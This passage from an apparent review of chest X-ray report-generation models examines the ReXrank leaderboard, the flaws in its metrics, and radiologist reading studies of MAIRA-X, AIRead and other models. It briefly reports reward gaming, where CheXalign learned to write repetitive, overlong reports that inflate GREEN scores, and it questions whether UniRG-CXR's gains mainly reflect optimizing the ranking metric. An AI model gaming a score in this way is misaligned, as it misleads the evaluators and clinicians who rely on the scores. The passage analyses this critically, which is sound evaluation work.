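| Test set | Where the X-rays come from | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| ReXGradient (private) | 67 sites across the United States | 10,000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | One hospital in Boston | 2,347 |
| IU X-ray | Indiana University | 590 |
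| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 200, of which 62 have a findings section |

For each study, the model receives the images along with the patient's age and sex, the reason for the exam, and a note of whether there was an earlier scan. It writes either the findings alone or the findings and the impression, and ReXrank ranks the two tasks separately. An early version of the ReXrank site had instructions for developers to get their model working well on the MIMIC-CXR test set and then submit it for scoring on the private test set.

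The first 16 models came from 10 institutions, and nearly all were specialist models, such as Microsoft's MAIRA-2 and Harvard's MedVersa. The one general-purpose entry is listed as GPT-4V, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its scores are a poor guide to the general-purpose models of 2026.

The board reports eight measures, most of which the previous section explained. SembScore, which is new here, is the similarity between the CheXbert labels of the generated and reference reports. The default ranking uses RadCliQ, the composite fitted to radiologists' error counts. The board averages RadCliQ over each test set and takes the reciprocal, so that higher is better. The original overall ranking was the plain average of the four reciprocals.

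Each test set gets a quarter of the weight in the overall average, so one CheXpert Plus study counts at least 50 times as much as one from the private set. Taking the reciprocal of RadCliQ also magnifies differences among good (low) scores. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the reciprocal by 0.11, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 raises it by 0.5. Easy test sets therefore influence the overall average more than hard ones.

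MedVersa led the first ranking, with 0.98 on ReXGradient and 0.92 on MIMIC-CXR, but came fourth on CheXpert Plus. Rajpurkar's laboratory developed both MedVersa and the RadCliQ metric. This is a reason to want other metrics and other evaluators, though it is not evidence of unfairness.

### Normal and abnormal studies

The laboratory then ran a competition from December 2024 to March 2025, which added eight models from five institutions. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues compared how all 24 models write the findings section of a report (*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, 2025, in the proceedings of the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026). They call the task "fundamentally unsolved" and say that even the best models write error-free reports in fewer than 45% of abnormal cases.

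That figure covers only the abnormal studies in ReXGradient, and "error-free" means free of *significant* errors. The numbers are much lower under a stricter count that also excludes reports with lesser errors a doctor might act on.

| Model | Abnormal, no significant error | Abnormal, no actionable error | Normal, no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 43.32% | 11.70% | 89.01% |
| CXRMate-ED | 43.05% | 13.00% | not given |
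| MAIRA-2 | 41.98% | 10.78% | 91.95% |

The best models made at least one actionable error in roughly seven out of eight abnormal studies. Most models made no actionable errors in 60% to 75% of normal studies.

Some of these errors will come from faults in the reference reports, or from comparisons with earlier scans, which the competition did not consistently supply. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of nearly 50 percentage points between normal and abnormal studies, especially since a model can do well on normal studies by writing stock sentences regardless of the image.

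A model can score well with stock sentences, as MoERad-IU shows. Trained on the Indiana reports, it had the best RadCliQ result of all 24 models on ReXGradient (a reciprocal of 1.018, against 1.008 for MedVersa). It scored 2.061 on the normal studies and 0.755 on the abnormal ones. When Zhang, Acosta and colleagues ranked the models on abnormal studies by FineRadScore, MoERad-IU came 13th. On MIMIC-CXR, where more patients are ill, it came 21st.

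A model's rank can also depend on the measure. The GPT-4V entry came 22nd on ReXGradient by FineRadScore and 10th by GREEN. RadCliQ and BERTScore correlate at 0.90 on the Indiana data, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because RadCliQ includes BERTScore as a component. GREEN and FineRadScore, which both use a model to judge reports, correlate at only 0.59.

Rankings also changed from site to site. Across 30 of the 67 sites, MAIRA-2 came first at eight and seldom fell below sixth. MedVersa came first at several sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. Some of this variation is probably noise. The top 19 models on ReXGradient had average FineRadScores between 2.11 and 2.22, so with a few hundred studies per site, small chance differences could move a model many places.

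Zhang, Acosta and colleagues suggest that models trained on more diverse data, such as MedVersa and MAIRA-2, performed more consistently across sites than models trained on more uniform data, such as Libra. Their results don't support this well, since the team names Libra and MAIRA-2 as the two most consistent models and MedVersa as a variable one. MedVersa was also trained to write reports on MIMIC-CXR alone.

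### One model, two test sets, two headline scores

Because models do so much better on normal studies, an average score depends heavily on how many normal studies the test set contains. Let $p$ be the share of normal studies, $N$ the model's success rate on them and $A$ its success rate on abnormal ones. The headline score is

$$S = pN + (1-p)A$$

MedVersa wrote reports without a significant error for 89.01% of normal X-rays and 43.32% of abnormal ones. A routine outpatient clinic might have 80% normal X-rays, and an intensive care unit might have 20%. MedVersa's overall rate would then be 0.8 × 89.01 + 0.2 × 43.32 = 79.9% at the clinic and 0.2 × 89.01 + 0.8 × 43.32 = 52.5% in the unit, even though its rates for normal and abnormal X-rays would be the same in both places.

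| | Clinic, 80% normal | Intensive care, 20% normal |
|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 79.9% | 52.5% |
| MAIRA-2 | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| The same normal report for everybody | 80% | 20% |

The case mix can also change the ranking. MAIRA-2 leads at the clinic, while MedVersa leads narrowly in intensive care. Their order switches when about 31% of studies are normal. The last row is for a hypothetical program that writes a normal report for every patient without using the image, assuming that this report has no significant errors on normal studies and at least one on every abnormal study. This program narrowly beats MedVersa at the clinic.

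The published averages for MAIRA-2 and MoERad-IU imply that roughly 40% of the ReXGradient studies are normal. If so, MedVersa's rate over the whole set would be about 62%, which doesn't represent its rate on either normal or abnormal studies.

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested the image-blind program on ReXrank's versions of the three public test sets. For each dataset, they wrote a fixed report containing only normal findings, gave it to every patient, and compared it with the reports of 10 chest X-ray models. On IU X-ray, where the average reference report has only 0.65 significant findings, the fixed report made 0.38 significant errors per study and the best model 0.37. On MIMIC-CXR, with 2.9 significant findings per reference, the fixed report made 2.53 errors and the best model, CheXagent-2, made 2.08. Three of the ten models, including MAIRA-2 with 2.28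 errors, beat the fixed report on MIMIC-CXR by a statistically reliable margin. Across all three test sets, only 6 of the 30 model results were reliably better than the fixed report.

A high score on IU X-ray is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays. The MIMIC-CXR result is more encouraging, but the best models there conveyed only about half of the significant findings.

A model judge counts the errors by extracting the findings from both reports, matching them and grading the differences. Its counts agree with radiologists' counts of significant errors at a tau of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for GREEN on the same test set. Radiologists checked its decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors, but they agreed with only 75 of its 100 "significant" labels, so its absolute counts are probably somewhat too high.

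### UniRG-CXR: training on the scores

UniRG-CXR, which Microsoft Research introduced in January 2026, learns both from next-word prediction and from the scores of whole reports it writes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model with about 8 billion parameters. They used the training portions of all four ReXrank datasets, more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions.

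The model first went through ordinary visual instruction tuning, three passes over the data. Then came reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each study the model writes 16 different drafts, and a scoring program compares each with the reference report and gives it a reward $r_i$. The method then computes how far each draft is above or below the group:

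$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the 16 drafts and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes the word choices in above-average drafts more probable and those in below-average drafts less probable. A draft thus gains only by beating the model's other attempts on the same X-ray, which stops easy patients from dominating the training.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained in two steps with different rewards. In step 1, which took one pass over the data, the reward was

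$$R_1 = 0.370 \cdot \text{BERTScore} + 0.253 \cdot \text{SembScore} + 0.377 \cdot \text{RadGraph F1}$$

These weights are the coefficients of RadCliQ, with BLEU at zero. In step 2, another single pass, they added a term for clinical errors:

$$R_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{E + 1}$$

Here $E$ is the number of errors that a language model finds with CheXprompt, an error-counting measure that came with LLaVA-Rad. This term was added to the earlier ones with a weight of 0.5. It gives the strongest incentive to fix drafts that are already nearly right. Removing the only error in a draft raises the term by 0.5, while going from four errors to three raises it by 0.05. A further penalty discouraged the model from moving its word probabilities too far from those it had after step 1.

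The wrong-side draft and the correct paraphrase from the previous section show why the second step is needed. Both have the right CheXbert labels, so SembScore doesn't separate them. RadGraph F1 is 0.73 for the wrong-side draft and about 0.33 for the paraphrase, so the wrong-side draft leads by 0.377 × 0.40 = 0.15. BERTScore probably widens the lead. In step 1, the model therefore gets a higher reward for putting the effusion on the wrong side than for describing it correctly in unusual words. In step 2, the paraphrase has no errors and the wrong-side draft has one, which gives the paraphrase a 0.25 advantage. That is enough to offset the RadGraph difference, but perhaps not the RadGraph and BERTScore differences together.

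### How much of the gain is real

UniRG-CXR beat the previous best model by more than 50% on ReXrank's default score, on both ReXGradient and IU X-ray. That score is the reciprocal of RadCliQ, so a 50% gain means that RadCliQ fell by a third. Microsoft's *UniRG* announcement ranked the model first on ReXrank as of 22 January 2026 and described it as a research prototype that the company has not validated for clinical use.

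Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this. In an experiment using only MIMIC-CXR, the untrained base model scored 0.625, ordinary training raised that to 0.962, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 1.110. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.950. A reward based only on a model judge gave 0.77 on the MIMIC-CXR test set, compared with 1.23 for the full method. Removing the penalty for drifting away from step 1 lowered the score by 2.4%.

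Training data probably explains much of the rest. Gradient Health's collection has a public training portion of 140,000 studies, released after the 2025 competition, so UniRG-CXR, unlike the earlier entries, could learn the reporting habits behind the private test set. The fairest comparison uses two datasets that the researchers deliberately kept out of training. On IU X-ray, UniRG-CXR scored 2.01, against 1.48 for both MedVersa and MedGemma, Google's open medical model. On 11,815 studies from a proprietary collection, it scored 1.11, against 0.92 for MedGemma. These leads of 36% and 21% are substantial but well below its lead on the leaderboard.

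The more serious worry is that a model trained to raise a score may do so without writing better reports. Step 1 uses the same weights as the measure by which ReXrank ranks models, so a high rank shows mainly that the optimization worked. Corbière and colleagues cite CheXalign, an earlier project that used GREEN as its judge and ended up favouring reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. The GREEN formula can reward repetition because a draft with one matched finding and one error scores 1/2, but scores 3/4 if the judge counts the same finding three times.

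Liu, Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this kind of gaming. Their model, UniRG-CXR, also improved on RaTEScore, which was not in the reward. On CheXprompt, 14.8% of its reports had four or more errors, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma, but the model was trained on that measure in step 2. More convincingly, four radiologists viewed X-rays from CheXpert Plus alongside reports from UniRG-CXR, GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa, and rated UniRG-CXR's reports highest and found the fewest errors in them. The radiologists' agreement with each other was moderate, averaging 0.54, and was lowest on factual accuracy.

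The radiologists also found mistakes that could not be detected from the wording of a report alone. For a 55-year-old woman whose oesophagus had been removed, UniRG-CXR reported "Sternotomy wires", which hold the breastbone together after it has been cut open. One radiologist counted two clinically significant false statements in that report, the first about the wires. The reason given for the exam mentioned her operation, so the model may have guessed from that text that she had wires.

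UniRG-CXR can also take earlier scans as input. To test this, the researchers compared the models with a program that copied the patient's previous report. For patients on their fifth or later X-ray, copying scored 0.90 on the reciprocal of RadCliQ, where higher is better, GPT-5 scored 0.92 and UniRG-CXR scored 1.39. By this measure, GPT-5, a general-purpose model with access to the earlier report, was hardly better than copying it, while UniRG-CXR was clearly better.

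### Who leads in December 2026

Other ReXrank entries have since used reinforcement learning. In *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train CheXOne, a 3-billion-parameter model from Stanford that writes out its reasoning. They tested it on all four ReXrank datasets in April 2026.

XONE, from the Chinese company iFlytek Healthcare, currently leads ReXrank. It ranks first on all four test sets for the findings task, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *哈佛“刀尖考场”放榜！中国AI力压微软、谷歌，包揽四项冠军* (2026), published on 7 December. 量子位's *1万例未公开病例盲测第一！讯飞医疗影像大模型登顶哈佛ReXrank* (2026), published the same day, describes XONE as a version that iFlytek built to validate its technology. The company's full imaging model already runs in provincial image archives in China, where doctors can use it to draft reports.

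ReXrank now also scores reports with CRIMSON and has a separate track for answering questions about X-rays. 新智元 reports that the old GPT-4V entry gets negative scores on several test sets. These are presumably CRIMSON scores, in which case a blank normal template would be more useful than GPT-4V's drafts. CRIMSON gives no credit for normal findings, so stock sentences should do less to raise a model's rank. It also comes from Rajpurkar's laboratory, and developers can train models to score well on it, as they did with RadCliQ.

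### Leakage, new hospitals and harm

The private test set prevents developers from training on the test reports, but it does much less to prevent subtler leakage. On the early board, nine of the ten models in the MIMIC-CXR column had an asterisk, meaning they had been trained on that dataset. The training and test patients were different, but their X-rays came from the same hospital and their reports from the same department. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues found that models generally did best on the test set that matched their training data. Developers can also run the public test sets as often as they like and submit whichever version scores best, so over time a test set becomes a tuning set. The private set now has a similar weakness because the ReXGradient training data is public.

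MedVersa's rank varied between first and 20th place, which suggests that a model's good average over 67 American sites does not predict its result at another site. The average predicts even less about a hospital in another country. All the reports are in English. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients also needs a sample with its usual mix of normal and abnormal X-rays.

ReXrank also cannot measure harm to patients. RadCliQ does not account for how urgent a finding is, and FineRadScore and CRIMSON grade severity from the text of the generated and reference reports, without any information about what happened to the patient. A draft that wrongly includes a pneumothorax gets the same score whether a radiologist deletes the error or nobody checks the draft, in which case the patient may get an unnecessary chest drain.

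## MAIRA-X and other chest X-ray models judged by radiologists

A radiologist looking at the X-ray can catch errors that ReXrank's text comparisons miss, including errors in the reference report. Several research groups have therefore asked radiologists to rate generated and human-written reports for the same X-rays without telling them which was which. The most detailed of these studies tested MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray model that Microsoft built with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes both the model and the study.

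### From MAIRA-2 to MAIRA-X

MAIRA-X extends MAIRA-2, the Microsoft model released with RadFact. MAIRA-2 writes the findings section of a report and can mark where each finding lies in the image. Microsoft trained it mostly on public datasets. MAIRA-X keeps the design but has a larger language model and was trained on the archive of a single hospital group.

The model receives up to three images: the current frontal view, the current side view and the previous frontal view. It also receives the full text of the previous report, the note about which earlier scan to compare with, and the clinical question. By removing these inputs in earlier tests, the MAIRA-2 team found that they improved clinical accuracy and that the previous image and report reduced references to scans that don't exist.

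Three images at 1,369 visual tokens each come to 4,107 tokens, already more than the standard Vicuna-13B language model can take. The team rescaled the model's position numbering by a factor of 1.5 to fit about 6,000 tokens.

The image encoder, RAD-DINO-X, learned from chest X-rays without their reports, so unlike LLaVA-Rad's encoder, it is not biased towards the distinctions radiologists write down. The team then froze the encoder and trained the connector and the language model to predict the next word, as described in the first section. One pass over the data took 2 days and 18 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, and further passes brought no improvement.

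The data consist of 2,427,411 studies of 744,860 patients, with 4,123,776 images, from Mayo Clinic sites between 2007 and 2023. About 81% of the studies were used for training and the rest for tuning and testing, with no patient in more than one set. About 70% of the studies were of inpatients, and 70% had an earlier X-ray.

OpenAI's GPT-4o cleaned the old reports by splitting them into sections, removing dates and signatures, and adding to the findings whatever the radiologist had mentioned only in the impression. About 9% of the findings sections (222,582) had four words or fewer and meant that the X-ray was normal. On the advice of radiologists, the team replaced them all with the same three sentences about clear lungs, a normal heart outline and no pneumothorax or effusion. This makes the reports more explicit, but it adds statements that no radiologist wrote. The repetition also probably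 makes a model trained on these reports more likely to write stock sentences.

### Scoring lines and tubes

Lines and tubes are the catheters, drains and breathing tubes that hospital staff insert into patients. Doctors use X-rays to check where the tips are. A breathing tube that has slid too far down, for example, may send air into only one lung. Nearly 24% of the Mayo studies show at least one line or tube, and those studies show about two on average. Of the devices in the Mayo reports, 7.7% were in the wrong place.

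Older measures can barely register such an error. CheXbert has a single label, "support devices", for every line and tube, and it uses the same label for defibrillators, plates and screws. Sharma and colleagues therefore built RAD-LT-EVAL, in which GPT-4o converts each report into a structured list. It first picks out which types of device the report mentions. For each device it then records the side, the location of the tip, and the change since the last X-ray (new, moved, removed, unchanged or unclear). Radiologists had decided in advance which tip locations count as correct:

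| Device | Correct tip locations | Some incorrect locations |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 2 to 7 cm above the carina, where the windpipe divides | Right or left main airway, gullet |
| Central venous catheter | The large vein above the heart, or just inside the heart | Neck, arm, an artery |
| Feeding tube through the nose | Stomach or further down | Gullet, windpipe, space around the lung |
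| Chest tube | Upper, middle or lower chest | Below the diaphragm, outside the chest |

The program does the same to the reference report and compares the two lists. Suppose the radiologist wrote that a central catheter was new and well placed and that the breathing tube ended 1 cm above the carina, while the model wrote that the catheter was unchanged and the breathing tube was in good position. The model gets full marks on CheXbert. On RAD-LT-EVAL, it gets full marks for the types and number of devices, but one error for change and one for placement. The placement error is the one that could hurt the patient.

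The team checked GPT-4o's lists against 115 reports that people had structured by hand. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.94 for device type, 0.91 for tip location and 0.88 for change. Scores near those values are therefore weak evidence about a model, because GPT-4o's lists are no more accurate than that.

On 40,006 Mayo test studies the two models scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | MAIRA-2 | MAIRA-X |
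|---|---|---|
| Type of device (F1) | 62.4 | 80.3 |
| Change since last X-ray (F1) | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| Placement, correct or incorrect (F1) | 70.9 | 79.6 |
| Incorrect placement only (F1) | 23.9 | 41.3 |
| Right number of devices, when there are three or more | 36.8 | 62.8 |
| RadFact precision | 49.0 | 67.4 |
| RadFact recall | 48.1 | 59.2 |

MAIRA-2 was not trained on Mayo reports, so part of its deficit comes from not having learned how Mayo radiologists write. This probably explains most of the gap on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, where MAIRA-X scored 39.0 and MAIRA-2 scored 15.7. It explains less of the gap in counting devices.

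MAIRA-X is weakest at identifying misplaced devices, even though the team showed it the misplaced examples twice as often in training. If its misses and false alarms were equally common, an F1 of 41.3 would mean it finds about four in ten misplaced devices. The true figure may be lower, because the program scores placement only for devices that appear in both reports. A misplaced tube that the model never mentions lowers the score for device type instead.

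Distances are a particular problem for these models. *MAIRA-2* includes the case of a patient on a breathing tube after a brain haemorrhage. MAIRA-2 and Google's Med-Gemini both wrote that the tube ended 4.5 cm above the carina, and radiologists who reviewed the two reports judged them clinically equivalent. Both models had made up the number, since neither receives a scale. It is the midpoint of the range that RAD-LT-EVAL counts as correct. A model that always writes a typical distance will be right for most patients but wrong for those whose tube has slipped. MAIRA-X has the same difficulty because it works on images resized to a standard number of pixels.

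### The Mayo Clinic reading study

The reading study used 600 X-ray studies from 2023 at Mayo's Rochester campus. The 300 in the target cohort had the mix of patients that the hospital expects in intensive care, the emergency department and the wards, and 238 of them had no lines or tubes. The 300 in the lines cohort each had at least one line or tube, and this cohort included extra cases of rare and misplaced devices.

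The nine raters were six senior radiologists, with 5 to 29 years of experience after training, and three third-year residents. Two seniors and a resident rated each report. They saw the X-rays, any earlier X-rays and the report split into sentences, but were not told whether a radiologist or MAIRA-X had written it. MAIRA-X had learned Mayo's house style, which should have made its reports hard to recognise.

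The reviewer corrected each error by changing a sentence or adding a missing one, and ignored matters of style. Critical errors could affect the patient's care or were ones a radiologist would need to tell the doctor about, such as a missed large effusion or a misplaced line. Other errors needed correction but would not change treatment. The team dropped 39 studies with missing or invalid ratings, which left 561 studies and 1,683 evaluations of each kind of report.

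| | Radiologists' reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Reports acceptable as written | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Reports with an omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with an error in an existing sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Errors of any kind per report | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The sentence-level figures for MAIRA-X and radiologists are almost identical, and they are the least informative. Most sentences in a chest X-ray report are easy, so nearly all of them are right whoever writes them. The measure also seems to leave out omissions, since a missing sentence can't be marked. The two kinds of report differ most in omissions. MAIRA-X was about one and a half times as likely as a radiologist to leave something out, but only slightly more likely to write something wrong.

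The reviewers often disagreed. Of 671 corrections, 553 (82%) were each made by only one of the three reviewers. One generated report described the tip of a new central catheter as being in the large vein above the heart. One reviewer accepted this, another changed the location to a vein further up, and the third wrote that the catheter was looping in the neck. The last two both called the error critical, but their corrections can't both be right.

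Sharma and colleagues measured the agreement on report scores with Kendall's coefficient of concordance. For $m$ raters who each rank $n$ reports, and leaving ties aside,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each report's rank total and the average total. $W$ is 1 if all the raters agree. Here it averaged 0.44, which the team calls moderate. But with three raters, $W$ averages about 0.33 even if they score at random. The average correlation between two raters is

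$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{3 \times 0.44 - 1}{2} = 0.16$$

which is weak.

Because of this disagreement, the three most senior radiologists re-reviewed every case in which anyone had marked a critical error and decided by majority. The rate of critical errors fell to 3.1% for MAIRA-X (about 17 of 561 reports) and to 1.2% for the radiologists' reports (about 7 of 561). This review removed more than half of the critical errors in the human reports but only a third of those in the generated ones, so the ratio of generated to human error rates rose from 1.5 to about 2.6. The senior radiologists reviewed only cases that had already been marked, so they did not look for errors in cases where all three first reviewers had found none.

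The generated reports again did poorly on misplaced devices. The team compared each report with the version a reviewer had corrected. For incorrect placements in the lines cohort, pooled over all devices, the F1 was 86.6 for the radiologists' reports and 49.5 for the generated ones. GPT-4o extracted the placements, so the scores are noisy, but the gap is far too large to be explained by noise alone. The team thinks the gap arose because misplaced devices were rare in the training data.

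The published examples of radiologists' reports have underscores in place of dates, which suggests that the reviewers saw versions GPT-4o had already cleaned. If so, the cleaning may have introduced some of the errors they found in the "original" reports, which would make the true gap between the radiologists' and the generated reports larger.

### Whether the gap matters

Taken at face value, the study means that 46 of every 1,000 MAIRA-X reports would contain a critical error, compared with 30 of every 1,000 written by radiologists. By the seniors' count, the figures are 31 and 12. A hospital that sent out MAIRA-X's reports unread would therefore send out 16 to 19 more reports with critical errors per 1,000 X-rays than one whose radiologists wrote them. The lines cohort contained more difficult patients than usual, so ordinary rates would probably be lower for both. Sharma and colleagues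 propose using the model to draft reports for radiologists to correct, in which case the harm depends on how many errors the radiologists catch.

The study found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 2.85, which excludes zero. The interval is about as narrow as 1,683 independent evaluations would give, but the evaluations covered only 561 chest X-ray studies, each evaluated three times. An interval that accounted for this would probably be a little wider, though unlikely to include zero.

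It was not a comfortable size, however. The team chose 600 studies for practical reasons, without a power calculation. The usual formula for the number of evaluations of each kind needed to detect a difference between two rates four times out of five is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.030$ and $p_2 = 0.046$, this gives about 2,200, more than the 1,683 available. Within either cohort alone, the study was more likely to miss a gap of this size than to detect it. So the lack of a significant difference in one cohort is not evidence that there is no difference.

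Sharma and colleagues also compared their results with those for Flamingo-CXR, an earlier model whose reports contained a critical error in 18% of cases. Different radiologists judged those reports, which were for MIMIC-CXR patients, so the comparison shows at most that models are improving.

### A specialist model against GPT-4 with vision

The largest of the other studies by number of ratings comes from South Korea. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) trained a specialist model on 8,838,719 pairs of frontal X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. They tested it on 2,145 X-rays from four public datasets and from their own data not used in training. Four radiologists rated three reports for each X-ray, written by the model, a radiologist and GPT-4 with vision, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time.

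A report counted as acceptable if the rater would have signed it unchanged. The raters accepted 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, 70.5% of the specialist model's and 29.6% of GPT-4's. In a ranking of the three, however, the specialist model's reports came first 60.0% of the time. The radiologists' reports most often came second (54.7%), according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*, and GPT-4's most often came last (73.6%).

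The raters often preferred the model's report to the radiologist's, yet were slightly less willing to sign it. These results are compatible because a preference only compares two reports and doesn't show whether either is acceptable. The ranking alone would suggest that the model had overtaken radiologists, while the acceptance rates alone would suggest that it had nearly caught up.

GPT-4 was a weak baseline. *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* (2024) had already concluded that it was not interpreting chest X-rays in any meaningful way. Even when told which conditions were present, it wrote less accurate reports than a smaller language model trained for the task. The ranking was therefore in effect a comparison of the other two reports.

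Hong and colleagues also checked the findings in the model's reports against radiologists' labels. The model identified 181 of 190 pneumothoraces (95.3%) and 138 of 149 cases of air under the skin (92.6%). These results are good, and there are enough cases to give them some weight, but the model still missed 9 pneumothoraces, which can kill within hours if they grow.

Another Korean group, led by Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital, reached a similar result without reference reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists judged a model's reports in three clinical settings and found more than 85% of them acceptable, about the same share as for reports written by radiologists.

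### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on the same 478 patients, who had come to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or breathing problems. All the patients had a chest CT on the same day as the X-ray, so the researchers could check the models against CT, a better standard than another report.

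Four of the models are open: MAIRA-2, Harvard's MedVersa, Google's MedGemma and Alibaba's Lingshu. The fifth, AIRead, is a commercial model from Soombit.ai, and Hong and colleagues tested an early version of it. AIRead has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports. Its encoder marks suspicious regions and sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and the language model then writes the report from that result. Soombit.ai offers it for research only.

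Three thoracic radiologists, with one to four years of experience after specialist training, rated all six reports for each patient in random order, looking at the X-ray but not the CT. They used RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review scale, where a score of 3b means an unacceptable miss that probably matters clinically. They also rated whether each report was acceptable, either as written or after a minor revision. The table gives percentages of the 1,434 ratings for each source.

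| Source | Median length in words | RADPEER 3b | Acceptable, as written or after minor revision | Acceptable as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% |

AIRead beat the radiologists on every measure here, whether a resident or a fully qualified radiologist had written the original report. These results call for caution because Soombit.ai appears among the paper's affiliations and the three raters are also authors. The radiologists were writing in a hospital emergency department, partly during a national strike by junior doctors, and their reports, with a median length of five words, left out a great deal on purpose. Blinding can't have worked well either,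 because a 275-word report is easy to tell from a five-word one. Radiologists in Korea write briefly, so the raters may have favoured the short reports.

The open models were also at a disadvantage because they received a single frontal view, with blanks in place of the earlier scans and clinical details that MAIRA-2 was designed to use. Lim and colleagues found hallucinations in 17.4% of MAIRA-2's reports, using the term for information that a single frontal view can't supply, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, a measurement or a conversation with another doctor. Their definition doesn't cover invented findings, so AIRead's rate of 0.3% shows only that it avoids phrases of this kind.

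The CT scans are the reference for invented and missed findings. The next table counts patients for the two most common abnormalities. Lung opacity here means any area of the lung that looks denser than it should, as in pneumonia.

| Source | Opacities reported, of 257 on CT | Opacities reported in 221 patients without one | Effusions reported, of 202 on CT | Effusions reported in 276 patients without one |
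|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 156 | 33 | 87 | 7 |
| AIRead | 200 | 65 | 138 | 22 |
| MedGemma | 197 | 116 | 145 | 69 |
| MAIRA-2 | 132 | 38 | 88 | 24 |
| MedVersa | 101 | 29 | 97 | 8 |
| Lingshu | 42 | 24 | 43 | 27 |

A CT scan shows small effusions and faint opacities that no one could see on an X-ray, so all the sources miss many. AIRead found 44 more opacities and 51 more effusions than the radiologists, but it also reported 32 more false opacities and 15 more false effusions. That trade-off is arguably a good one in an emergency department, but it differs from the radiologists', and the acceptability ratings don't show the difference.

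MedGemma is the more worrying case. It reported an opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none, yet the raters found 71.4% of its reports acceptable, close to the radiologists' 74.3%. Its long reports list one possibility after another, which helps on a scale that mainly penalizes misses. The program that extracts findings from the text may also have counted some of those possibilities as positive, which would inflate the number of false alarms.

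### From "acceptable" to "safe"

The argument from these studies to clinical use is simple. Hospitals already rely on radiologists' reports, errors included, so if radiologists rate a model's reports as highly as those of their colleagues, the hospital loses nothing by using them. The argument needs a stable standard of what radiologists' reports are worth, and the studies don't supply one. This is how often raters would have left a report exactly as it was:

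| Study | Radiologists' reports | Best model's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 84.6% | 79.3% (MAIRA-X) |
| Hong and colleagues | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | 43.5% | 58.2% (AIRead) |

The radiologists' own score ranges from 43.5% to 84.6%. AIRead's lead in Seoul and MAIRA-X's deficit in Rochester therefore depend as much on the reports they were compared with as on the models themselves. Nobody has run both models on the same patients.

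A few terrible reports barely change an acceptance rate, because it is an average. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), three radiologists evaluated a new model's reports on 135 X-rays, chosen to cover 14 kinds of finding. They rated 89.6% of the reports "overall correct", which combines 60.7% that were completely correct and 28.9% that had minor omissions. Six reports (4.44%) were completely wrong. With so few cases, the true rate of completely wrong reports could be between about 1.6% and 9.4%. One radiologist made the first assessment and the other two reviewed it, so the three opinions were not independent.

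Larger studies run into the same limit with rarer errors. If some dangerous mistake never occurs in $n$ reports, the highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 561 studies at the Mayo Clinic this gives 0.53%, or one report in 190. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day could see such a mistake every other day, and that would still be consistent with the study. The emergency patients in Seoul included seven with an enlarged aorta, ten with the tiny scattered nodules that can mean tuberculosis throughout the body, and one with free air in the abdomen. Neither the five models nor the radiologists reported any of the nodules or the free air. Some of these findings may be invisible on an X-ray, but a single case isn't enough to determine whether a finding was invisible or missed.

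**Disagreement between raters.** Lim and colleagues give Fleiss' kappa for their raters, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For 3b ratings it was 0.379 on MAIRA-2's reports, 0.210 on the radiologists' and only 0.069 on AIRead's. If $p$ is the share of reports that get a 3b, then the probability that a second rater agrees with a first rater's 3b is

$$p + \kappa\,(1 - p)$$

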